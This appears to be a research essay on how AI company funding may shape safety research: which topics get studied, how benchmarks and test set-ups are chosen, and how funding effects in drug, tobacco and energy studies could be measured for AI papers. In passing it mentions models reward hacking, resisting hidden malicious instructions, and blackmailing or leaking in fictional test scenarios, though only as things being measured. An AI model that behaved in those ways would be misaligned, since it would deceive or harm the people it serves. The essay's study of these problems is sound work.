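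The 4% and 6% figures are low partly because they are shares of all generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or better at writing code. Strauss and colleagues classified only about 39% of the papers in the eight areas as being about safety or reliability. In finance the figure was 18%, so most of those papers were probably about using AI in finance rather than its dangers there. If only safety papers are counted, the eight areas make up roughly 16% of the research by companies and universities combined. That is much higher than 4%, but whether it is too little depends on the baseline.

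The keywords can also miss relevant papers. The terms for medicine are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper about patients asking a chatbot for a diagnosis might not have been counted. The terms for behaviour include "reward-hacking", which is when a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. This is often a problem in training rather than in products in use.

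### What the small gap implies

The gap of about 1.5 percentage points between companies and universities comes almost entirely from medicine and finance. Without those two areas, the shares would be 3.4% for companies and 3.7% for universities. Several of the six universities have medical schools and the companies don't, which could explain much of the difference in medicine.

Universities also published on misinformation at nearly three times the companies' rate, while companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Companies have a strong reason to stop a chatbot from inventing facts, because errors make it a worse product. They may have less reason to stop it from writing convincing propaganda, since it could do that while working as designed.

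Companies and universities published at almost the same rates on persuasion, auditing and copyright, the areas where the gaps should be clearest if companies were steering their researchers away from embarrassing subjects. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and companies had acknowledged the risk of persuasion in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The numbers are small, with six company papers on behaviour and two on copyright, so they could miss a modest difference. But they give little support to the idea that company researchers avoid such topics more than academics do.

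A small gap between the topics that companies and academics study could result from agenda capture, which changes what the whole field studies. Companies will naturally study their own products, so a field they had not influenced at all might have a large gap, with academics working on what companies ignored. A thoroughly captured field would have almost no gap, but so would a field in which everyone had independently reached the same view of what matters.

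Researchers at the six universities often move to AI companies and back, so the universities are also an imperfect benchmark for independence. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the universities and the companies, which is evidence against direct collaboration as the main channel of influence, but not against funding or hopes of a job. It would be better to compare academics with each other. If those who took company money moved away from misinformation and bias while similar colleagues did not, that would be evidence that researchers adapt to their funders. If the money went to people who had never worked on those subjects, that would suggest that companies choose researchers whose work already suits them.

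### Other reasons for neglect

Strauss and colleagues emphasize lack of data above other explanations for why outsiders publish so little on products in use. Companies hold the records of what people ask their products and how the products respond, while academics rely on old or partial collections of chats and on incidents that reach the press. This could explain the shortage of university research, but it can't explain why companies, which have the data, also publish so little. If access were the main obstacle, companies should be well ahead of universities across the eight areas, but they are clearly ahead only on accuracy.

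Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to such records, with the most sensitive material open only to auditors and regulators. A law requiring this would also test whether a lack of data has kept academics from studying persuasion and misinformation in large numbers. If few of them took up these topics after gaining access, something else was holding them back.

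Some problems are easier to make progress on than others. A researcher can find out within weeks whether a new way of using human feedback improves a model, but the effect of a chatbot on lonely teenagers might take years to establish. Delaney and colleagues give a similar reason for the lack of research on power-seeking, which is that the models of 2024 weren't capable enough to seek power in a very worrying way. If this explanation is right, neglected topics should grow when they become easier, whoever benefits, as research on model organisms seems to have done. Universities and companies should also neglect the same topics, and they mostly do.

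Companies may also study topics they don't publish on. Delaney and colleagues thought this especially likely for robustness, because a paper on defending a model can help people attack it. They also thought companies might withhold research on honesty that gave them a commercial advantage. Strauss and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Competition may be the reason, but output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Counting staff or job advertisements by topic would give some idea of what companies work on, whether or not they publish it.

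The last explanation is that people at the companies sincerely fear a catastrophe and choose their topics accordingly. Strauss and colleagues accept this but count it as part of the problem. They describe concern with existential risk as an ideology that, together with commercial incentives, has drawn research away from present harms. Whether this counts as drift depends on the baseline, as it does with Sarah Shoker's similar complaint, and the baseline can't be determined from the papers themselves.

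The topics companies study can help to separate fear of catastrophe from commercial interest, but only where the two motives would lead to different choices. Research on human feedback serves both, so it doesn't help to separate them. Accuracy is good for business and has little to do with extinction, and companies publish on it at twice the universities' rate. Work on control and model organisms is mostly relevant to extinction and has little commercial value. Companies published almost nothing on these two topics up to mid-2024, which favours the commercial explanation, but later work on model organisms at both Anthropic and OpenAI favours sincere concern, so both motives are probably at work.

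Neither study has a separate category for research on whether companies should stop training more capable models, or on how governments could verify that they had stopped. All 11 of Delaney and colleagues' categories concern how to develop AI safely. Strauss and colleagues have a category for policy and governance, but it covers everything from technical standards to corporate transparency. Research on stopping is the most awkward kind for the companies, yet it could disappear from the field without changing any of the published figures.

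## Which benchmarks and tests are chosen

Researchers who agree on a topic still have to choose how to test it, and that choice can determine the result before anyone collects data. Drug companies provide the clearest examples. Around 2000, several companies that sold rival schizophrenia drugs paid for head-to-head trials, which compare two active drugs instead of a drug and a placebo. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials. Two doctors read the abstracts with the drugs' names and doses removed and judged which drug each one favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

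### How a drug trial can favour its sponsor

Some sponsors of drug trials chose doses that put the competing drug at a disadvantage. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects without extra benefit. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials by olanzapine's competitors often capped it at 15 mg, although 20 mg was its most effective dose.

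The choice of patients can also weaken a comparator. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began testing newer drugs against it, so some patients had probably already tried it without improving. Including them would make risperidone look worse, and the trial reports seldom specified whether they had been excluded.

A sponsor can also measure many outcomes and emphasise the favourable ones. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter responding to Heres and colleagues, describes a trial of olanzapine against risperidone that olanzapine's manufacturer paid for. The drugs did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract stressed olanzapine's advantage. With 25 measures and the usual 5% significance level, one or two would differ by luck even if the drugs were equally good.

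Heres and colleagues cautioned that most of the possible biases they found were subtle, and that they couldn't prove any had changed a result. The companies' trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which were too small to show much. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies, leaving out unblinded ones because those had favoured sponsors. Sponsorship made little difference to the pooled results. The abstracts may therefore have been more biased than the data behind them.

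The pattern extends beyond schizophrenia. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) analysed 319 head-to-head trials published in 2011, each with at least 100 patients. The experimental treatment did well in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 63% of the others. After adjustment for trial size and design, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding.

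Trial design also mattered. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. In some of the schizophrenia trials, the margin was so wide that a new drug could pass with just over 60% of the existing drug's effect. In the 2011 sample, 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials that tested for non-inferiority or equivalence succeeded. A letter, *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* (2016), reported that 20 of the 28 without industry funding (71%) also succeeded. Such designs are easier to pass whoever funds the trial, but companies chose them more often. About 31% of industry-funded trials used one, compared with about a fifth of the rest.

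Sponsors may also win honestly. Flacco and colleagues note that companies run many small studies before a large trial and may only pay for the large one when they expect to win. They couldn't tell how much of the gap came from this, from better-run trials, from slanted designs or from unpublished failures. Trials funded jointly by the companies that own the competing drugs would help, since neither company would accept a design that favoured the other, but only three of the 319 trials were funded this way.

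### The same choices in AI tests

A weak comparator in AI might be an old score for a competitor's model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, notes that companies have made such comparisons in tests of general ability. It also criticises reports that describe a model as better than the average human without saying how expert the humans were. A company could compare the same model with novices to make it look impressive, or with specialists to make it look harmless.

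Test results depend on the set-up, including how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and whether filters surround it. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test based on government regulations, safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 among models judged on their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores reflect well on the filtered services but don't show what either model would do without the filters. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so a weak set-up suits the company. A company that gives its model few attempts or poor tools may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something dangerous.

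The choice of outcome becomes the choice of metric. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that called everything unsafe would get

F1 = 2 × share of records that are unsafe ÷ (1 + share of records that are unsafe)

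Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models scored. Its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Wang and colleagues also ran 18 models through R-Judge and two other benchmarks of agent safety. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. Each column of this table has a different winner among the 18 models (higher is safer):

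| Model | R-Judge (balanced accuracy) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | **0.85** | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | 0.59 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0.52 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta could each truthfully have advertised the safest model of the 18, much as each drug company had a trial in which its own drug won. This can happen even if every benchmark is sound, because they measure different things. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the small Llama model's high score may be partly due to its inability to complete the tasks.

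### Safety tests that reward capability

A company's models will usually do well on a safety test if the test mostly measures general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how many tests do. They took 26 chat models and combined the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capabilities score. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That single score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated

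capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between the capabilities score and the safety score

A correlation of 100% means that the safety test ranks models in exactly the same order as general ability does, and −100% means that it reverses the order. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several safety tests had higher correlations with capability than that:

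| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
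| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. They accused Google DeepMind of citing gains on one such test, a set of questions from a bias benchmark called BBQ. BBQ's designers had included those questions as a contrast to the ones that measure bias.

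The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. It counts GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions that researchers borrow for experiments on supervising AI. A high correlation with capability doesn't make a test invalid. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their TruthfulQA scores should improve, but the developer's safety team may not deserve the credit. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve, and that anyone who publishes a new safety test should also publish its correlation with capability.

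One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work, questioned an undefined "slope" that appeared alongside correlation in a diagram. The two differ because correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between models. If a much more capable model scores only 2 points higher on a safety test, the correlation can be almost perfect even though the company can claim little improvement in safety.

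Later studies found weaker links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Wang and colleagues found that a score based on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Adding newer models changed the last two figures to 0.34 and −0.16. Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18.

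*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. More capable models were harder to attack (a correlation of −0.47 between general knowledge and successful attacks), but the link almost disappeared once the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. That adjustment removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues measured, so the result does not contradict theirs. The later studies mostly used new tests of behaviour, and Ren and colleagues had found low or negative correlations for several tests of that kind in 2024. The 2024 figures are a reason for caution about particular tests, many of them now old, rather than about safety testing as a whole.

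*Safetywashing* also offers explanations that don't involve company money. Outside researchers may present capability work as safety research to win grants, and readers may accept a paper as safety research because a well-known safety researcher wrote it. The popularity of a test that rewards capability is therefore weak evidence of capture. The evidence would be stronger if companies used such tests more than equally well-informed outsiders did, but nobody appears to have compared the two groups.

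### Choosing the best of 27

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and choose the better one. It mainly measures general quality, but Ren and colleagues included it among their alignment benchmarks and found that its correlation with capability was 62%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model on the leaderboard before choosing one to release. Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

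The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high by chance. Two versions that did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

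Large companies also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena leaderboard's data, while 83 models with openly available weights received less than a third combined. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

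LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the claims. According to LMArena, any developer may test multiple versions, and the bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes after a release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also said, according to The Decoder, that the rankings include only models that companies have released.

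New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having chosen, from 27 candidates, the one that best suits Arena's users. The version of Llama 4 tested on Arena also differed from the one people downloaded. LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters.

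Singh and colleagues also have a stake in the dispute. Many of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclosed this, and others could easily repeat the experiment with identical copies. The case shows that companies have selected among results when a leaderboard's rules allowed it, but not that they do so with safety tests, where a good score brings less publicity.

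### Who owns the questions

The company being tested sometimes pays for the test. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these 300 and has the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

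Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them more. In a reply on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI staff said they had not used it to guide o3's development either.

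A company that owns a test can gain an advantage even without training on the answers, because it can see which kinds of problems its models fail and work on those, while competitors can't. The 50 reserved solutions provide a check. If OpenAI's models did much worse on those problems than on equally hard ones, while other companies' models did not, that would suggest an unfair advantage. However, bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the reserved set did not yet exist when the dispute began.

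FrontierMath measures mathematical ability and has no direct bearing on safety. The same contract for a safety test would be more worrying, because a company could learn to pass the test without making its model safer, and outsiders might rely on the result when deciding whether to allow a release.

### What the companies' own reports include

Companies choose which safety tests to include in their system cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared 100 such documents from a range of developers. More than 90% covered technical categories, but often fewer than half covered categories critical to safety.

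The Atlas also summarises the reports on several leading models of 2025. The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 both include cybersecurity. GPT-5's report stands out for its tests by several outside organisations, and also covers biological risks, deception and sycophancy. Claude 4.5's report includes investigations of reward hacking, studies of the model's internal workings and an assessment of its welfare. For Google's Gemini 3, the Atlas mentions safety evaluations and frontier safety without listing individual tests. The summaries give only highlights, so a report may cover topics that its summary omits.

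Even so, the summaries are evidence that companies also report unflattering tests. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models look worse on tests of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, yet OpenAI reports on both areas. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger helped write the blackmail scenarios that Wang and colleagues used. Those scenarios can embarrass any developer, including Anthropic. But alarming results can also be good publicity, because a model that could help carry out a cyberattack must be capable.

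The most informative tests might be those that a company reported for one model and dropped for the next. No published study appears to have counted them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for presenting published test results, leaves tracking the completeness of reports over time to future work. A count would need to record each test's version and set-up as well as its name, because a company can keep a test but change its settings so much that the new score can't be compared with the old one.

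### Measuring bias in the choice of tests

The signature to look for is that tests on which the sponsor's models do well are over-represented relative to tests of equal validity:

test-choice gap = share of reported tests that favour the sponsor − share of equally valid tests that favour the sponsor

To calculate it, a panel with no ties to the companies would first list the tests it considered equally good measures of a given risk, without seeing any scores. Someone would then run all of them on the same models with the same settings. A test would count as favouring the sponsor if the sponsor's model scored better than the median model.

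In an invented example, the panel lists 40 tests and the company's model beats the median on 20 of them. The company reports ten of the 40, and its model beats the median on eight of those. The gap between the two shares is 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points. If the company had chosen its ten tests at random, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 3%. If the model were the safest available, it would beat the median on most of the 40 tests, so both shares would be high and the gap would be small.

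Experts may not agree on which tests are equally valid. The schizophrenia trials suggest another measure that doesn't require them to, a comparison between rivals:

home advantage = A's lead over B on the tests that A reports − A's lead over B on the tests that B reports

If A's model beats B's by 6 points on A's tests and loses by 4 on B's tests, the home advantage is 10 points. A difference in the models' overall quality would largely cancel out because it would affect both sets of tests. Nobody appears to have calculated either measure for AI safety tests.

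Both measures could be positive for innocent reasons. A company that worries about hidden malicious instructions will train its models to resist them and test whether they do, so it will tend to report tests that its models pass. If the company chose its tests before seeing the results and reported the bad results too, that would suggest its priorities were sincere. Tests that it ran but never reported would suggest cherry-picking.

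Companies also retire tests that have become too easy. In *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), models already averaged more than 0.9 on about a third of the safety tasks, and a test that every model passes can't show which is safer. If this is why companies drop tests, the dropped tests should be ones on which all models score highly, including competitors'. Dropping a test just after a model's score fell from 0.8 to 0.6 would be much more suspicious. Tests of dangerous abilities are different, because a model that gets nearly everything right may have the ability being tested. A company that retires such a test should replace it with a harder one or treat the model as dangerous.

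Cost and effort are another ordinary reason for choosing a test. A test with free, ready-made software takes far less money and work than one that needs human experts or a laboratory, so everyone will use it more, including academics and government testers. If companies favour tests that suit their own models even among those that take about the same money and work, cost and effort can't be the explanation.

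Registering tests in advance would settle many of these doubts. Before testing a model, a company would give an outside body a list of the tests, settings and metrics it planned to use, then later explain anything it left out. For drug trials, Heres and colleagues also suggested asking the competitor to propose the dose of its own drug. An AI company that compares its model with a rival's could let the rival choose the settings for the rival's model.

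## Whether sponsored work reaches more favourable conclusions

A company that influences who does research, on which topics and with which tests may also change what the papers conclude. Researchers can check for this, without knowing how it happens, by comparing industry-funded studies with other studies. If the industry-funded studies reach conclusions that favour the industry more often, the difference is called a funding effect. Medical researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to Sismondo (2021) in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

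### How to estimate a funding effect

An investigator collects studies of similar questions and sorts them by who paid. Coders then read each study and record whether its conclusion favours the sponsor's product. They should not know who the sponsor was, because some conclusions are ambiguous. "Equally effective and somewhat better tolerated" could be coded as favourable or neutral, and a coder who expects industry bias may be more likely to choose favourable when they know a company paid.

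The usual summary is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of sponsored studies with a favourable conclusion ÷ share of other studies with a favourable conclusion

If 67 of 100 sponsored studies and 50 of 100 unsponsored studies favour the product, the ratio is 1.34. A ratio of 1 means no funding effect.

Finally, the investigator adjusts for quality by comparing equally rigorous studies. Careless studies may exaggerate a product's benefits regardless of who funds them, so if the gap disappears after this adjustment, carelessness probably explains it. But the investigator can adjust for too much. If a sponsor gets good results by choosing weak comparators, comparing only studies with the same comparator removes part of the effect the investigator is trying to measure.

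### Drugs and medical devices

The standard estimate for medicine comes from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The current version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

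| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio, industry to other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

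Industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. Another 19 papers compared the size of the drugs' effects, but reported it too differently for their results to be combined.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In surgery, five of 11 studies found an association between sponsorship and positive outcomes, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a larger study. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

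A study can also be too small to detect an effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant association in 67 trials of ingredients such as probiotics in infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with seven of the 11 trials with other funding (64%). The ratio of these two rates is 1.26, close to the ratio for drugs. With only 11 trials in the comparison group, the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 0.8 to about 2, so they provide little evidence that infant formula research is free of the problem.

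### When the quality of the studies is the same

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether industry studies used worse methods. They found no difference between industry and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed which treatment came next, kept track of patients or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment). Weaknesses in these methods therefore can't explain why industry studies were more favourable.

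These checks mostly concern whether a trial answered its own question well. A trial can pass all of them even if its sponsor gave the competing drug at too low a dose, and checking published trials one by one can't reveal how many the company never published. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard quality assessments can't explain. That is reasonable, but the same numbers would appear if companies ran sound trials and mostly tested drugs that worked.

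The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently. If 90% of independent studies had conclusions that agreed with their results, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that about 75% of industry studies did. A drug that works should produce good results, so its merits don't explain a conclusion that goes beyond them. Still, this finding rests on six papers, and wording is probably not the main source of the funding effect, because the efficacy results themselves favoured sponsors by a ratio of 1.27.

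### Reviews of passive smoking

The gap was much larger in tobacco research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. They recorded each review's conclusion, rated its quality and checked whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. Lisa Bero also worked on the Cochrane review.

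When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only industry ties predicted the conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with ties were 88 times more likely to find passive smoking harmless, and people still repeat the figure. But 88 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of favourable conclusions per unfavourable one in each group. The ratio of 94% to 13% is about 7. This is the figure comparable to the 1.34 for drugs, and it is still much larger.

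Reviews have an advantage over trials as evidence of a funding effect. A drug company can choose to test its most promising drug, but everyone who reviewed passive smoking was judging the same exposure and could read the same studies, so the tobacco industry couldn't have got more favourable conclusions by choosing a more promising subject.

Barnes and Bero compared finished articles, so they couldn't tell whether the tobacco industry had funded authors who already favoured its position or whether authors had adapted their conclusions to suit it. The distinction hardly mattered to a reader in 1995 who wanted to know whether passive smoking was dangerous. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so most readers couldn't have taken the funding into account.

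### University energy centres and natural gas

University research centres resemble AI safety groups more closely than drug trials do, because they publish reports on many subjects and try to influence policy. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) covers 26 energy centres in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It uses each centre's main donors to classify how dependent the centre is on fossil fuel companies. It then applies VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of text by fixed rules, to 1,168,194 sentences that mention energy sources.

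Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables such as wind and hydropower. Their tone was as positive as that of the American Gas Association, which promotes gas. Centres that depended less on fossil fuel money wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas.

Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University dispute the finding in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). Bordoff works at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres in the fossil-funded group, and Almond is a professor at the school to which the centre belongs. Bordoff and Heal point out that VADER measures the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so a sentence celebrating getting rid of natural gas would get a high score. They asked ChatGPT to rate the sentiment towards gas in 1,556 of the Columbia centre's sentences about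 gas. VADER had rated 68% as positive, while ChatGPT rated 24% as positive and 65% as neutral.

About a third of the "sentences" were headings, page numbers, references and text jumbled together from neighbouring columns. VADER rated almost 80% of these as positive. The Columbia report with the highest score for gas got it from a garbled passage largely about Middle East politics.

The 68% figure is plainly unreliable. But Almond and colleagues' finding concerns the gap between centres, and a program that makes the same mistakes for every centre would usually narrow a gap rather than create one. Bordoff and Heal give ChatGPT's scores only for Columbia, so readers can't tell from their comment whether better coding would make the gap smaller or larger.

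Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. The Columbia centre writes about geopolitics and energy markets, including what happened when Russia cut gas exports to Europe. Many of the centres in the comparison group focus on climate change and discuss gas mainly as a source of emissions. Their reports would describe gas differently from Columbia's even if neither had a sponsor. Harvard's Belfer Center covers topics closer to Columbia's, but Almond and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

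Bordoff and Heal also found results in the study that don't fit a simple funding effect. Most of the donor companies earn far more from oil than from gas, yet the centres with less fossil funding wrote more favourably about oil. Bordoff and Heal write in their longer *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) that Almond and colleagues acknowledge they have no causal evidence.

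The study also found that fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were more positive when they mentioned the centres' own funders. This comparison partly avoids the problem of different topics. The difference could be bias, or the centres may just have been thanking their donors. Overall, the energy study is much weaker evidence of a funding effect than the research on drugs and tobacco.

### Likely winners and different questions

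Companies may get more favourable results because they pay for trials they expect to win. Comparing trials from rival sponsors can at least partly rule this out, unlike comparing industry trials with independent ones. The rival manufacturers in the schizophrenia trials described earlier couldn't both have been right about which drug was better, so good judgement can't explain their results.

Research questions also differ less among head-to-head trials within one class of drugs. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another drug. All but three measured only surrogate outcomes, and the trials varied little in design. The conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of trials and the comparator in 15%. Trials were more likely to favour whichever drug the sponsor made.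 The questions can still differ, because a sponsor can choose the dose.

Other evidence is compatible with both bias and good judgement. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. Outside partners may have restrained the companies' bias, or companies may have fully funded the trials they were most confident in and sought partners for the rest.

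The objection about likely winners also applies to AI. A safety team may try ten ways to stop a model from deceiving people and write up only the two that worked. Even if every result the team published was sound, its papers would be more encouraging than those of an academic who tested and reported all ten.

### What the test would involve for AI safety papers

No well-known study has sorted AI safety papers by sponsor and compared their conclusions. In their large counts of papers, Delaney et al. and Strauss et al. classified them by topic, not by conclusion.

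Deciding what counts as favourable is harder than in medicine, because an alarming finding about a model can also suit its developer. Coders should therefore keep reassurance about risk separate from support for the companies' continued work. They could record whether each paper supports, opposes or takes no position on four claims:

- The safeguard or training method in the paper works well enough for developers to rely on it now.
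- The risk that the paper examines is low in current models.
- Developers can deal with the problem while they go on training more capable models.
- Developers should delay some training or releases until someone has solved the problem.

Agreement with the fourth claim would count as against the companies' interest. Coders should also see and judge the results and the abstract separately, because the Cochrane review found that conclusions matched results less often in industry studies than in others.

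At least two people without company ties should code each paper, and a third should settle disagreements. They would need copies with author names, affiliations, acknowledgements and model names removed. That won't always hide the sponsor, since an experiment on an unreleased model almost identifies the company, so coders should also guess who paid for each paper. If they often guess correctly, the investigator can check whether the funding effect is just as large in papers where they guessed wrong.

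A language model could code thousands of papers cheaply, but most of the best models belong to companies with a stake in the answer. The dispute over natural gas shows how much the choice of program can matter. An investigator could use models from several competing companies and compare each model's coding with the human coders' on a few hundred papers.

The investigator should sort the papers into three groups: those with company authors, those by outsiders who had company money or special access, and those with none of these ties. The second group matters most for agenda capture, because employees are expected to write favourably about their employer. To address the objection about likely winners, the investigator could also compare company papers' conclusions about the company's own models with their conclusions about competitors' models.

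The number of papers needed depends on how common favourable conclusions are in the independent group. For an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.34 at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator would need roughly these numbers:

| Favourable share, independent papers | Favourable share, company papers | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 340 |
| 50% | 67% | 130 |
| 70% | 94% | 40 |

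A comparison of that size is feasible. Strauss and colleagues' figures imply about 260 safety papers from five companies and 430 from six universities up to March 2025, with credit for joint work divided between them. But papers that take no position on a claim can't be used, and papers from the same team are likely to agree with one another. If teams wrote five papers each and those papers were moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), the number of papers needed would rise from 130 to about 235.

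Poor coding would be an even bigger problem. If coders misclassified a random fifth of the papers in each group, the apparent ratio in the 50% case would fall from 1.34 to 1.20, and the investigator would need about 370 papers per group instead of 130. Writing clear definitions would be a better use of time than collecting extra papers.

A positive result could still reflect what company researchers had learned from unreleased models, so papers by government testers would be a useful comparison here too.

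### Anthropic's risk report and an outside review

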